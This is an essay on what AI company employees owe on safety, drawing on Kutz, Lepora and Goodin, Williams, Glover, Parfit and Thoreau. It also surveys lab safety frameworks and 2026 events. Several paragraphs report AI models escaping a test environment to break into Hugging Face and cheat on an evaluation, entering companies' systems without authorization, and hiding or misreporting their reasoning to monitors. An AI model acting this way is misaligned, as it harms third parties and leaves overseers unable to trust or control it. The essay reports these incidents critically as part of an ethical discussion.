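# What staff of AI companies owe on safety: reform from inside, disclosure, refusal and resignation

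## The question, the companies and the people who work for them

A frontier AI company, often called a lab, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many of the people who work at these companies think the technology could do catastrophic harm, and many of them are paid partly in shares, which gain value as the company does well. This combination raises the ethical question of whether these employees have a professional duty to press their company for safer practice, and how much that duty can require of them.

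Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more able than themselves. In September 2026 he wrote publicly that AI could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He attributed the industry's pace to commercial incentives and to developers' belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. According to Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"*, he stays at Anthropic to make such outcomes less likely. Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Someone in a job like his works to make the models safer, which also helps make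 them fit to sell, and usually owns part of the company that sells them. Some people who agree with Marks about the risk see this as the best use of a worried person's time, while others see it as a comfortable way to go on adding to the danger.

### What the staff do, and who decides

Engineers first pre-train a model, having it learn from an enormous body of text and other data. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for passing tests. Inference teams run the finished model for customers. Other staff test models for dangerous abilities, or work on alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. Security staff guard the weights, the numbers that determine how the model operates. Product staff turn the model into something people pay for, and policy staff deal with governments.

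People move between these jobs. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by the end of November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, and that it then announced it would move more than 100 others.

An individual researcher has little say in whether the company trains or releases a model. A manager can change what a team tests or how long it spends testing, but more senior people make the large decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with training and release. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term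 Benefit Trust, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that rivals already create. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and have the support of a majority of voting shareholders.

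OpenAI has a similar chain. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's directors also work under an unusual restriction. When the company restructured, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains.

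Staff can therefore give their opinions on these decisions but have no vote, though they do have some bargaining power. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the companies fear their employees will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to hire and keep the people they need. Companies can also close the offices where an employee might take a concern. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary, the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Less than three months earlier, the company had listed its Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its legal-compliance rules.

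### Laws, promises and lawful risks

A safety framework is a published document in which a company sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards for a model that reaches it include automated filters on dangerous requests and controls against theft of the weights. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. These later served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

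An employee who objects to something the company has done needs to know what kind of wrong it is. The company may have broken a law, for instance by failing to report a serious incident that California requires it to report. It may have broken its own promise, for instance by skipping a test it had publicly promised to run. Or it may have obeyed every law and kept every promise but still taken a risk the employee thinks is indefensible.

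Companies also change their promises. Until April 2025 OpenAI had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". It then revised its framework to allow itself to release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's original policy of 2023 committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a list of plans it expects to carry out whatever others do, and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. It now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, chiefly when it has a significant lead, or when every close competitor has strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. A company that rewrites a promise before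 acting on the new version has not broken it, though staff who joined because of the old wording may still feel a loss.

Where a law obliges a company to follow its published framework, breaking a promise in that framework can be illegal, so it matters which document covers a practice. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets legal requirements. The company reserves its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator thezvi relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework is the weaker of its two, with nothing binding on models that the company uses only internally.

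It can be hard to hold a company to a promise even if the promise hasn't changed. Anthropic's strictest threshold concerns AI that automates AI research, and would be crossed if, for example, that automation doubled the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. This may not meet the threshold, despite sounding similar, because Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress, and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the wording. An employee could therefore be right that the company has reached the dangerous point but be unable to show that it broke its promise.

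Some risks come from entirely legal conduct, such as lobbying. Wiblin's example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. The bill would let the government halt a company's training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and proved an imminent risk to a single federal court, and the order would lapse after 45 days. Calvin's list of grievances also includes $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin by listing choices that had lost the company money or favour, including delaying its Mythos model and supporting California's safety law.

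Most of the concerns that staff have voiced in public are about lawful risks and weakened promises, partly because few laws apply. AI companies in the United States more or less police themselves, as Scripps News observed in *'Gambling with our lives'*.

### Shares, and five courses of action

Equity means shares, or rights to shares, that a company gives its staff as part of their pay. An employee usually comes to own them gradually, on a schedule called vesting, and normally loses any that have not vested when she leaves. If a company promises an engineer 4,000 shares, vesting in equal parts over four years, and she resigns after two, she keeps 2,000 and gives up the rest, whatever they are worth by then. Her equity gives her a reason to want the company to prosper and, because it vests over time, a separate reason to stay.

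An employee who wants safety reform, meaning a change in the company's rules, spending, testing, release decisions or lobbying that would reduce serious harm, has five courses open:

- Internal advocacy is pressing for the change through managers, committees, the board or open discussion inside the company.
- Collective action is doing so together with colleagues. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 that asked the US government to regulate the technology.
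- Disclosure, or whistleblowing, is telling someone able to act, inside or outside the company, about suspected danger or wrongdoing, and going beyond the ordinary line of management to do it.
- Conscientious refusal is openly declining particular work on moral grounds while remaining employed. A researcher might decline to help train a new model but carry on testing existing ones.
- Resignation is leaving, either quietly or with a public explanation such as the one Jacob Coxon gave when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

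People combine these four courses, and some conduct falls between them. Marks, for example, published his fears under his own name and kept his job. He disclosed an opinion about the industry rather than a confidential fact about his employer.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For years, the fear that developers might lose control of an AI system rested mainly on argument and laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged the break-in, IBTimes UK reported in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

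Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its model Claude had entered real companies' systems without authorization, as Protos reported in *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. By November the count was four, all during cybersecurity evaluations run by an outside partner, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). How much these episodes prove is debatable. Anthropic at first told Congress in a letter that misconfigured tests explained its incidents better than any fault in the model's goals, but according to Calvin, it later walked the letter back.

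Senior people then became unusually blunt. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them. Two days later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Marks wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority.

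By late November the worry had narrowed to the companies' unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, some of which had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Staff also feared that executives would put profit first. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what share of several thousand employees agrees with them. Neither company dismissed the substance of the report. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.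 Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January while it strengthened security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

### Whether there is a wrong to reform

Some critics think the danger is overstated, arguing that extinction scenarios depend on enormous assumptions about future capabilities and draw attention away from scams, disinformation, lost jobs and lost privacy, as Tom's Guide reports in *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Others suspect the companies of advertising their own power to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favors the largest firms. VandeHei and Allen reject that charge after months of talking to insiders, though they concede that the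 warnings are too vague for outsiders to check.

The companies' own documents give the sceptics some support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in the company's models is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. Hubinger also thinks the immediate risk from current models is low.

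These findings concern existing models, however, and Hubinger worries about the next stage, in which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic says its assessment is limited partly because the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgement that no present test can confirm or refute, and a reasonable person could put it much lower. The charge of salesmanship is less convincing against staff who want their employer to withhold its best products. Staff also face the opposite suspicion. David Krueger of the nonprofit Evitable thinks some Anthropic workers have become too accepting of the company's approach, as IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*. An employee who agrees with the sceptics may still find something to reform, since exaggerated warnings and neglected present harms would also be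 faults.

Another defence is that a careful company does not add to the danger, even though the danger is real. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that several groups can build powerful AI whatever any one of them does, so the size of the risk depends on how they build it. A careful competitor publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its good practices attract talented recruits, which pushes rivals to match them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes that it leaves total risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and finds that those companies then take much more interest in it. If he is right, working at Anthropic may contribute to safety and involve no wrong that staff need to make up for.

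Amodei's evidence is largely his own experience, and he has an obvious stake in the conclusion. He also concedes that the lead that gives a careful company more influence speeds up the whole field. Coxon calls the reasoning a "hubristic gamble", in which people race because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. The companies' record on promises is also awkward for Amodei, because both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering what rivals might do when OpenAI loosened its framework in 2025 and Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause in 2026. The six-week delay to January counts in Amodei's favor. It is a real sacrifice in a field where, by his estimate, only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

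The defence also holds only as long as the company is careful. As thezvi observes, a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation needs. The people who train and test the models are often the first to see a standard slip. An employee who accepts Amodei's whole argument still has a reason to object when that happens, because the case for working there depends on the company keeping to the standard.

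## Judging how far one's own work contributes to the danger

Suppose an employee concludes that her company is taking a risk it should not take. She did not make the decision, and her own work may be fixing data pipelines or interviewing job candidates. Before she can ask what she owes, she has to decide whether she is partly responsible for the wrong and, if so, how much. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility complicity. A person is complicit in a wrong that others commit if she knowingly contributes to it or takes part in it.

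### Taking part, whatever difference one makes

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz questioned two assumptions that most people grow up with. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave, describes them as the beliefs that a person is responsible for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. In a large organisation, these assumptions can excuse everybody. If a company of 5,000 people would have trained the same model even if any one of them had been absent, then no individual made a difference, and under these assumptions nobody is responsible for the harm the model causes.

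Kutz instead makes responsibility depend on taking part. Under his Complicity Principle, a person who intentionally participates in a group's wrong is accountable for what the group does together, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in full in Pauer-Studer 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). In his everyday example, one friend buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese. Each does so for the sake of the picnic, and each can truly say "we had a picnic". An engineer can say "we trained the model" in the same sense, and would probably be glad to take that shared credit if the model led to a cure for a disease.

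Kutz expects employees to reply that they do a small job and have nothing to do with the company's wider aims. He describes an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Even if the engineer doubts the company's aims, he is complicit because he keeps working for it. Kutz also describes Miriam, a pacifist in a university laboratory whose research, funded by the Defense Department, will probably end up in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, and Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the project the department is paying for. An AI researcher who says he only cleans up training data is in Miriam's position, because the company wants clean data to train a model.

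Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too heavily on psychology. Kutz argues that Miriam could not keep believing her own story, but people who are good at rationalising keep up such stories for years. Pauer-Studer instead asks whether a person's description of her job is coherent given the aims and rules of the institution that creates the job, whatever she manages to believe. This test is more useful to someone examining her own conduct because it doesn't require her to trust her feelings. She can write down how she describes her job to friends and check whether the description leaves out what the company is paying for.

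Kutz's principle fits AI companies less neatly than it fits arms makers, because land mines are meant to maim people, whereas nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI is aiming at a catastrophe. According to the publisher's summary, Kutz's *Complicity* has a separate chapter on people who aid a wrong without intending to promote it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues for expanding the principle to people who take part knowingly. Staff do intend to build the models, however, and Kutz's principle covers harm that a group causes as well as wrongs it sets out to do. The principle's greater drawback for employees is that it makes both the head of pre-training and the person who books his flights accountable, without establishing how accountable each of them is.

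### Degrees of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They hold that a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrong and knows, or could and should have known, that she is contributing and that the act is wrong. They criticise Kutz for conflating participating with contributing. Someone who gives money to a Scout troop, for example, contributes to its project without joining the troop. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells computing power to an AI company can be complicit in what the company does with it. An employee of the AI company will usually meet both Kutz's test and Lepora and Goodin's.

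A person who meets the test bears pro tanto blame, which counts against her but may be outweighed by other considerations. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to doctors in commercial fertility clinics that promote unproven extra treatments. A doctor who offers the extras is complicit even if she has no seat on the board, because the clinic cannot sell most of them without a doctor. A colleague who knows about the extras and keeps quiet, but never offers them, contributes nothing and is guilty at most of acquiescence.

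Lepora and Goodin use four factors to judge how much blame a contributor bears:

- Badness is how wrong the main act is, considered apart from how much its authors are to blame for it.
- Responsibility depends on how freely the contributor acted and on what she knew, or should have known, about her contribution and about the wrong.
- Contribution depends on how central her act was, how close it came to the harm, how easily someone could reverse it, and whether she helped make the plan or only followed it.
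- Shared purpose is how far she wants what the wrongdoers want.

In the book, Lepora and Goodin describe blame as a function of these four things. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the function out as arithmetic:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility multiplies every other factor in blame, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but bears no blame. Someone who helps the robbers freely and knowingly can bear some blame even if she doesn't share their purpose.

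In this example, a company's leaders decide to release a model without the safeguards its abilities call for, and three employees have a part in it. All the numbers are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1. The badness of the release is 0.8 for all three employees. "Shared purpose" means how much each one wants the company to press ahead despite the risk.

| Employee | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
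|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-training engineer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| Safety tester | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Recruiter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The tester knows more about the danger than anyone else, so she is fully responsible, but she contributes less to it than the engineer does and does not want to take part in the rush. The recruiter knows little about it and is several steps away from the release.

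Now suppose the company cannot release the model until the tester signs a report calling it safe enough, and she signs although she thinks the tests were inadequate. Her contribution rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and her blame rises to 0.72, which is more than the engineer's, although her job title, salary and opinions have not changed. So an employee learns more about her contribution to the danger by asking which decisions depend on her work than by asking whether her team is called a safety team.

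The ranking also changes, for a worse reason, if the badness of the release falls below 0.5. The recruiter then overtakes the tester, because the formula adds shared purpose without multiplying it by badness. It seems odd that wanting a trivial wrong should count as heavily as wanting a terrible one. Hugo Slim, in his review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, calls the framework "a bit clunky" but thinks it will help people reason about their own predicament, and the exact scores are useful for little more than that.

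The formula also applies only to people who contribute to a wrong that others commit. Someone whose own acts constitute the wrong is a co-principal, in Lepora and Goodin's term, and bears full responsibility. In Reagle's examples, a researcher who improves facial recognition contributes to later abuses, while consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime are co-principals. If the company's wrong lies in releasing the model, the training engineer looks like a contributor. If training the model was already reckless, she committed the wrong herself, and 0.61 is too low. An employee should therefore state exactly what she thinks the wrong is before she scores anything.

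### "Someone else would do it"

The engineer may accept all this and still point out that if she refused, the company would hire someone else and release the model anyway. Her excuse depends on her replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she did not. Amodei applies the same reasoning to a whole company when he argues that powerful AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does.

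Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry but is in poor health and has no job, so his wife works to support him and their small children. This strains the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes these weapons. The chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George declines, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will speed up the research.

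If only outcomes matter, George should plainly take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would come more slowly. Williams objected to treating this answer as obvious, though he did not claim to prove that George must refuse. He thought that each person is specially responsible for his own actions, and that a theory requiring George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever doing so would produce better outcomes is an attack on his integrity.

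Safety-minded people at AI companies use the older chemist's argument. In the discussion under Remmelt Ellen's post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, which dates from before August 2024, one commenter argues that anyone who turns down a job at a leading AI company leaves it to someone less skilled and less concerned about safety. He extends this to jobs that make the models more capable, saying that managers find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a worried safety specialist. This argument claims that the worried person does the job in a better way, as George would by working slowly, which is a stronger claim than that the work makes no difference. It therefore doesn't apply to an engineer who trains models as fast as the next candidate would and never voices a concern.

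Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the excuse from the standpoint of people who care mainly about outcomes. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but every villager still goes hungry. Glover concluded that a person who does a hundredth of what it takes to cause a noticeable harm has caused a hundredth of that harm. He thought the excuse could sometimes be sound when a substitute really would do the same thing, but that people who use it tend to overlook side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others.

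In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit partly supports the excuse but also limits it. In one of his examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. I could be one of the four, or I could go elsewhere and save ten people alone while a fifth volunteer takes my place. I should save the ten, so it does matter whether someone else will step in. But if two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each gunman can say that his own shot changed nothing. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

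Ellen makes a practical version of the same point. He asks what would happen if the career advisers who send idealistic people to AI companies all stopped, and argues that a whole community would then see that it might need to restrict the work. An applicant cannot learn this by considering only whether someone else would take the job if she turned it down.

What the rest of the group knows may matter too. *Being implicated* discusses a man, Adam, who knowingly tips a toxic solvent into a lake. Many other people, told by a reliable source that the solvent is harmless, tip in enough to kill the fish many times over. The paper argues that it is fitting to be indignant at Adam's recklessness, but not to hold the dead fish against him. This changes if everyone knew the solvent was toxic. *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, by Collins and de Haan, similarly holds that common knowledge within a group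 makes each member blameworthy for more. Given the reported worry inside Anthropic and OpenAI about unreleased models, staff there can't easily be compared to the people who were told the solvent was harmless.

Under Lepora and Goodin's factors, being replaceable can lower a person's blame without removing it. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong needs it in every similar situation, and potentially essential if the wrong needs it in some of them. A back-up assassin is potentially essential because the first assassin might miss. If the engineer's replaceability halves her contribution from 0.6 to 0.3, her blame falls from 0.61 to 0.40, but she still ranks first.

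The excuse that one is replaceable is weakest for people with scarce skills. If only a few dozen people can manage a very large training run, a company that loses one may wait months for a substitute, who will probably come from another AI project and leave it short-staffed. A delay of that length matters where the leading companies are only a few months apart. High pay is some evidence of scarce skills, since companies rarely pay so much for someone they could quickly replace. An engineer who tells her manager that she is indispensable cannot consistently tell her friends that she is replaceable. A recruiter is usually easier to replace, though one who persuades a rare researcher to join may make a large difference. The excuse may get stronger for everyone as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

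Being hard to replace has the opposite implication for a good safety tester, because the company loses more protection if she leaves. That loss matters when she estimates the effect of leaving.

### A harm that may never happen

The weapons in Kutz's and Williams's examples are built to do harm, but a catastrophe from AI may never happen, and an employee could retire without having hurt anyone. Some damage has already occurred, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, but most of what staff fear is still only a possibility.

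Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, count "potentially causal" contributions as complicity, so their definition does not require the harm to occur. How bad they judge the wrong to be, however, does seem to depend on what happens. They imagine a scientist who sells the same bomb component to two governments, one of which tests its bomb in mid-ocean while the other bombs thousands of civilians. Other things being equal, they think the sale to the second government is worse. But if the scientist could not have told the buyers apart, the difference looks like luck.

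An employee deciding today can't know how things will turn out, so she has to judge the risk itself. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he passed, and a company that exposes the public to grave danger without good reason wrongs them in the same way. Some risks to others are acceptable, such as those of ordinary driving or prescribing medicine. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefits, the precautions and whether the people exposed have any say. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have had very little say in whether to take that risk.

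Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are very large. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should think hard about the same chance of killing a million. To use invented numbers, if a company of 5,000 people raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, each person's equal share of the increase would be two in a million, or 16,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion. Equal division is crude, and Parfit rejected it as a measure of what one person does, but the example shows why a tiny share of the risk should not by itself reassure anyone.

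The same arithmetic magnifies small chances of doing good. A tester who lowers the risk by two in a million saves 16,000 lives in expectation. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the totals mostly reflect guesses. An employee can at least check whether her conclusion changes when she uses different estimates. If her job looks acceptable only when she assumes the danger is far smaller than Hubinger believes, she should have reasons for thinking he is wrong.

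### Safety work that helps to sell the product

Ellen argues that these concerns apply even to safety staff, who may feel exempt, and that technical safety research inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind does more harm than good. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn those models into products. Research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. A visible safety effort makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Under competitive pressure, managers may also move safety researchers to commercial work they did not join to do.

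80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists jobs at these companies, disagreed with Ellen, replying that such a job, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. It argues that the line between safety and capabilities research is very blurred, and that much of the work that makes models more useful probably does not make them more dangerous. It also advises people to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen objects that many applicants click through to a vacancy without reading that advice.

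Neither side offers measurements, and the answer probably differs from one job to another. It depends on whether the company would have released the model without the safety work. If it would have, a tester who finds and fixes a flaw makes the public safer. If her work makes a release possible, she has to compare the lower risk of each release with the larger number of releases. Suppose, with invented figures again, that new safeguards cut the risk of a release from four units to one. If the company then releases three models where it would otherwise have released one, the total risk falls from four units to three. If it releases five, the total rises to five, even though each safeguard worked.

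Lepora and Goodin examine a grimmer case of the same kind. In 1994 aid agencies fed and treated Rwandan refugees in camps run by the militias that had committed the genocide. The militias diverted the aid, recruited in the camps and used the refugees as human shields. One nurse said, "I close my eyes and I treat people." Lepora and Goodin think the agencies contributed to the militias' abuses, and that their good intentions don't change this. They also think medical help was right at the height of the cholera epidemic, because so many people would have died without it. A safety researcher can likewise conclude that her work is worth doing while admitting that it helps her employer sell a dangerous product. Admitting this gives her a reason to keep checking whether the work is still worth doing, since the answer may change as the company changes.

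### The charge of wilful ignorance

Some critics accuse AI company staff of negligence or wilful ignorance. They say these clever people have heard the arguments about extinction many times, often from their own chief executives, and have no excuse for not taking them seriously. The charge fits Lepora and Goodin's test, which covers what a person should have known. Stanbury and colleagues consider a doctor wilfully ignorant if she routinely offers a treatment that anyone in her job ought to know is useless, but not if the manufacturer has hidden the bad results from her.

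Some critics go further and hold that ignorance is irrelevant, since the law can make a company pay for the harm its product causes even if it took every precaution. But that kind of liability settles who should pay without showing that anyone deserves blame.

Staff reply that someone who has studied the case for catastrophe and rejects it is disagreeing with her critics, not ignorant of their case. People like Marks and Hubinger plainly know about the danger, so a critic would have to argue that they misjudge what their presence achieves. Defenders also say that failing to examine the effects of one's work is an ordinary fault and no sign of unusually bad character. Critics reply convincingly that most people with this fault do not hold jobs with so much at stake, and that those who seek out such jobs take on a duty to examine what their work does.

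The charge is therefore true of only some staff. It is probably true of an employee who has never read her company's published risk report or a serious criticism of it, or who cannot name any finding that would persuade her that her work does more harm than good. It may also be true of someone who settled the question when she was hired and has not reconsidered it since the company rewrote its promises. Secrecy is a fair excuse for not knowing about an internal test, but a weaker one for an employee who noticed colleagues avoiding a subject and chose not to ask.

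Knowledge raises responsibility, but under Lepora and Goodin's test the recruiter in the example cannot lower hers by remaining uninformed. If an afternoon's reading would have told her most of what the engineer knows, her responsibility should be 0.9 rather than 0.5. Her blame then rises from 0.18 to 0.32, above that of the tester who did not have to sign anything.

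## What a contributor owes: withdrawal, modest effort or more

An employee who decides she is complicit in a dangerous practice still has to work out what she owes. On the withdrawal view, her first duty is to stop supporting the wrong, and she need not devote herself to ending it. On the modest view, taking part in a flawed institution is at most a limited wrong, and she can respond with real but limited efforts at reform. On the demanding view, people who contribute to the practice and benefit from it must press for reform even if that requires large personal sacrifices.

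The model-training engineer's company released a model without the safeguards its abilities called for. Suppose the company's leaders plan to do the same with the next model in six months. The engineer has worked there for three years and thinks the plan is reckless, but she has told only her husband. The three views imply quite different advice for her.

### Withdrawal: Thoreau and the tax-gatherer

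In his 1849 essay *On the Duty of Civil Disobedience*, first titled "Resistance to Civil Government", Thoreau explained why he had paid no poll tax for six years. He objected to living under a government that permitted slavery and was invading Mexico. Massachusetts jailed him for one night, until someone else paid the tax.

Thoreau thought that a man may have other concerns and need not devote himself to eradicating even the most enormous wrong, such as slavery. But he must "wash his hands of it" and give it no practical support. If he is pursuing his own interests while "sitting upon another man's shoulders", he should get off before continuing.

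Thoreau also tolerated ordinary faults in government, which he called the friction of the machine and was content to let wear smooth. A tax on imported goods would not have troubled him much, because he could do without the goods. What he would not accept was a government requiring a person to be the agent of injustice to someone else. By this standard, the engineer need not resign whenever her company does something foolish. A reckless release is different, because the company would be using her work to put other people in danger.

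Thoreau thought official channels, such as petitions to the governor or the legislature, took up too much of a person's life, and he asked what he was supposed to do if nobody listened. He complained that thousands of people opposed slavery, regretted it and sometimes petitioned, but did "nothing in earnest and with effect". He argued that people who disapprove of a government while still supporting it are its most conscientious supporters, and often "the most serious obstacles to reform". A critic could say the same of a worried, hard-working AI researcher. When a tax-gatherer asked Thoreau what he should do, Thoreau answered, "If you really wish to do any thing, resign your office."

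Thoreau would probably have told the engineer to leave too. He might not have been satisfied with a transfer to the billing team, since he wrote that he refused the tax as a whole rather than over any particular item, and did not care to trace where his dollar went. Yet he kept paying the highway tax because he wanted to be a good neighbour, so his withdrawal was incomplete. If the engineer moves to a company that makes hospital software and never thinks about AI again, she has done everything the withdrawal view requires.

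This advice seems stronger when applied to a job than to a state. Thoreau was born in Massachusetts, and he once gave the town clerk a written statement that he did not wish to be counted as a member of any society he had not joined. The engineer joined her company by applying and signing a contract, and she can resign by letter without being jailed. She is more like the tax-gatherer than like Thoreau, because the tax-gatherer, as Thoreau pointed out, had chosen to be an agent of the government.

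But an engineer also has more to lose by withdrawing than a taxpayer does, because she loses access to the people who decide about the release. Thoreau expected this objection and replied that those who fear losing their influence in prison do not know how much more eloquently a person can fight injustice after suffering a little of it. That may be true of a researcher who resigns in public, as Coxon did, but it is not true of one who leaves quietly, which the withdrawal view permits.

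She may also end her own part in the harm while the harm continues. Somebody paid Thoreau's tax, so the state lost nothing, much as a company loses little when it quickly replaces an engineer. Thoreau predicted that slavery in America would end if one honest man in Massachusetts gave up holding slaves, withdrew his support and went to jail for it, but it ended in 1865, after a civil war. He could answer that he wasn't relying on results. He wrote that someone who has unjustly taken a plank from a drowning man must give it back, even if that means drowning.

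The plank is his best example, but it doesn't fit the engineer well. The drowning man gets his plank back, whereas the public is in the same danger as before if someone else takes over her training run. She has only stopped being one of the people endangering them. That matters even if a substitute is waiting, for the reason Williams gave in George's case. But it matters less than preventing the harm, and an engineer with a real chance of stopping the release would have a poor excuse for leaving early to avoid taking part.

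The plank example also raises the question of what the engineer owes for her past work. She helped to train the model that is already on sale, and it will keep running after she leaves. She may owe more than her withdrawal, just as a person who has sat on someone's shoulders for three years may owe him more than getting off.

### Modest effort: making up for one's part

The position has no established name, so "modest view" is only a description. People usually arrive at it by noticing that nobody avoids complicity altogether. Most adults pay taxes to governments that do some unjust things and buy clothes without knowing who made them. If every such tie required people to withdraw or spend their lives protesting, hardly anyone could meet the standard, and flawed institutions would lose the members most willing to improve them. It seems more reasonable to ask people to do their own work honestly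 and put some real effort into improving the institution.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge developed a stricter and more exact version in his work on world poverty. In *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* (2005), he argues that citizens of rich countries, together with the elites of most poor ones, harm the global poor by imposing economic rules that foreseeably keep them in severe poverty, when different rules would spare most of them.

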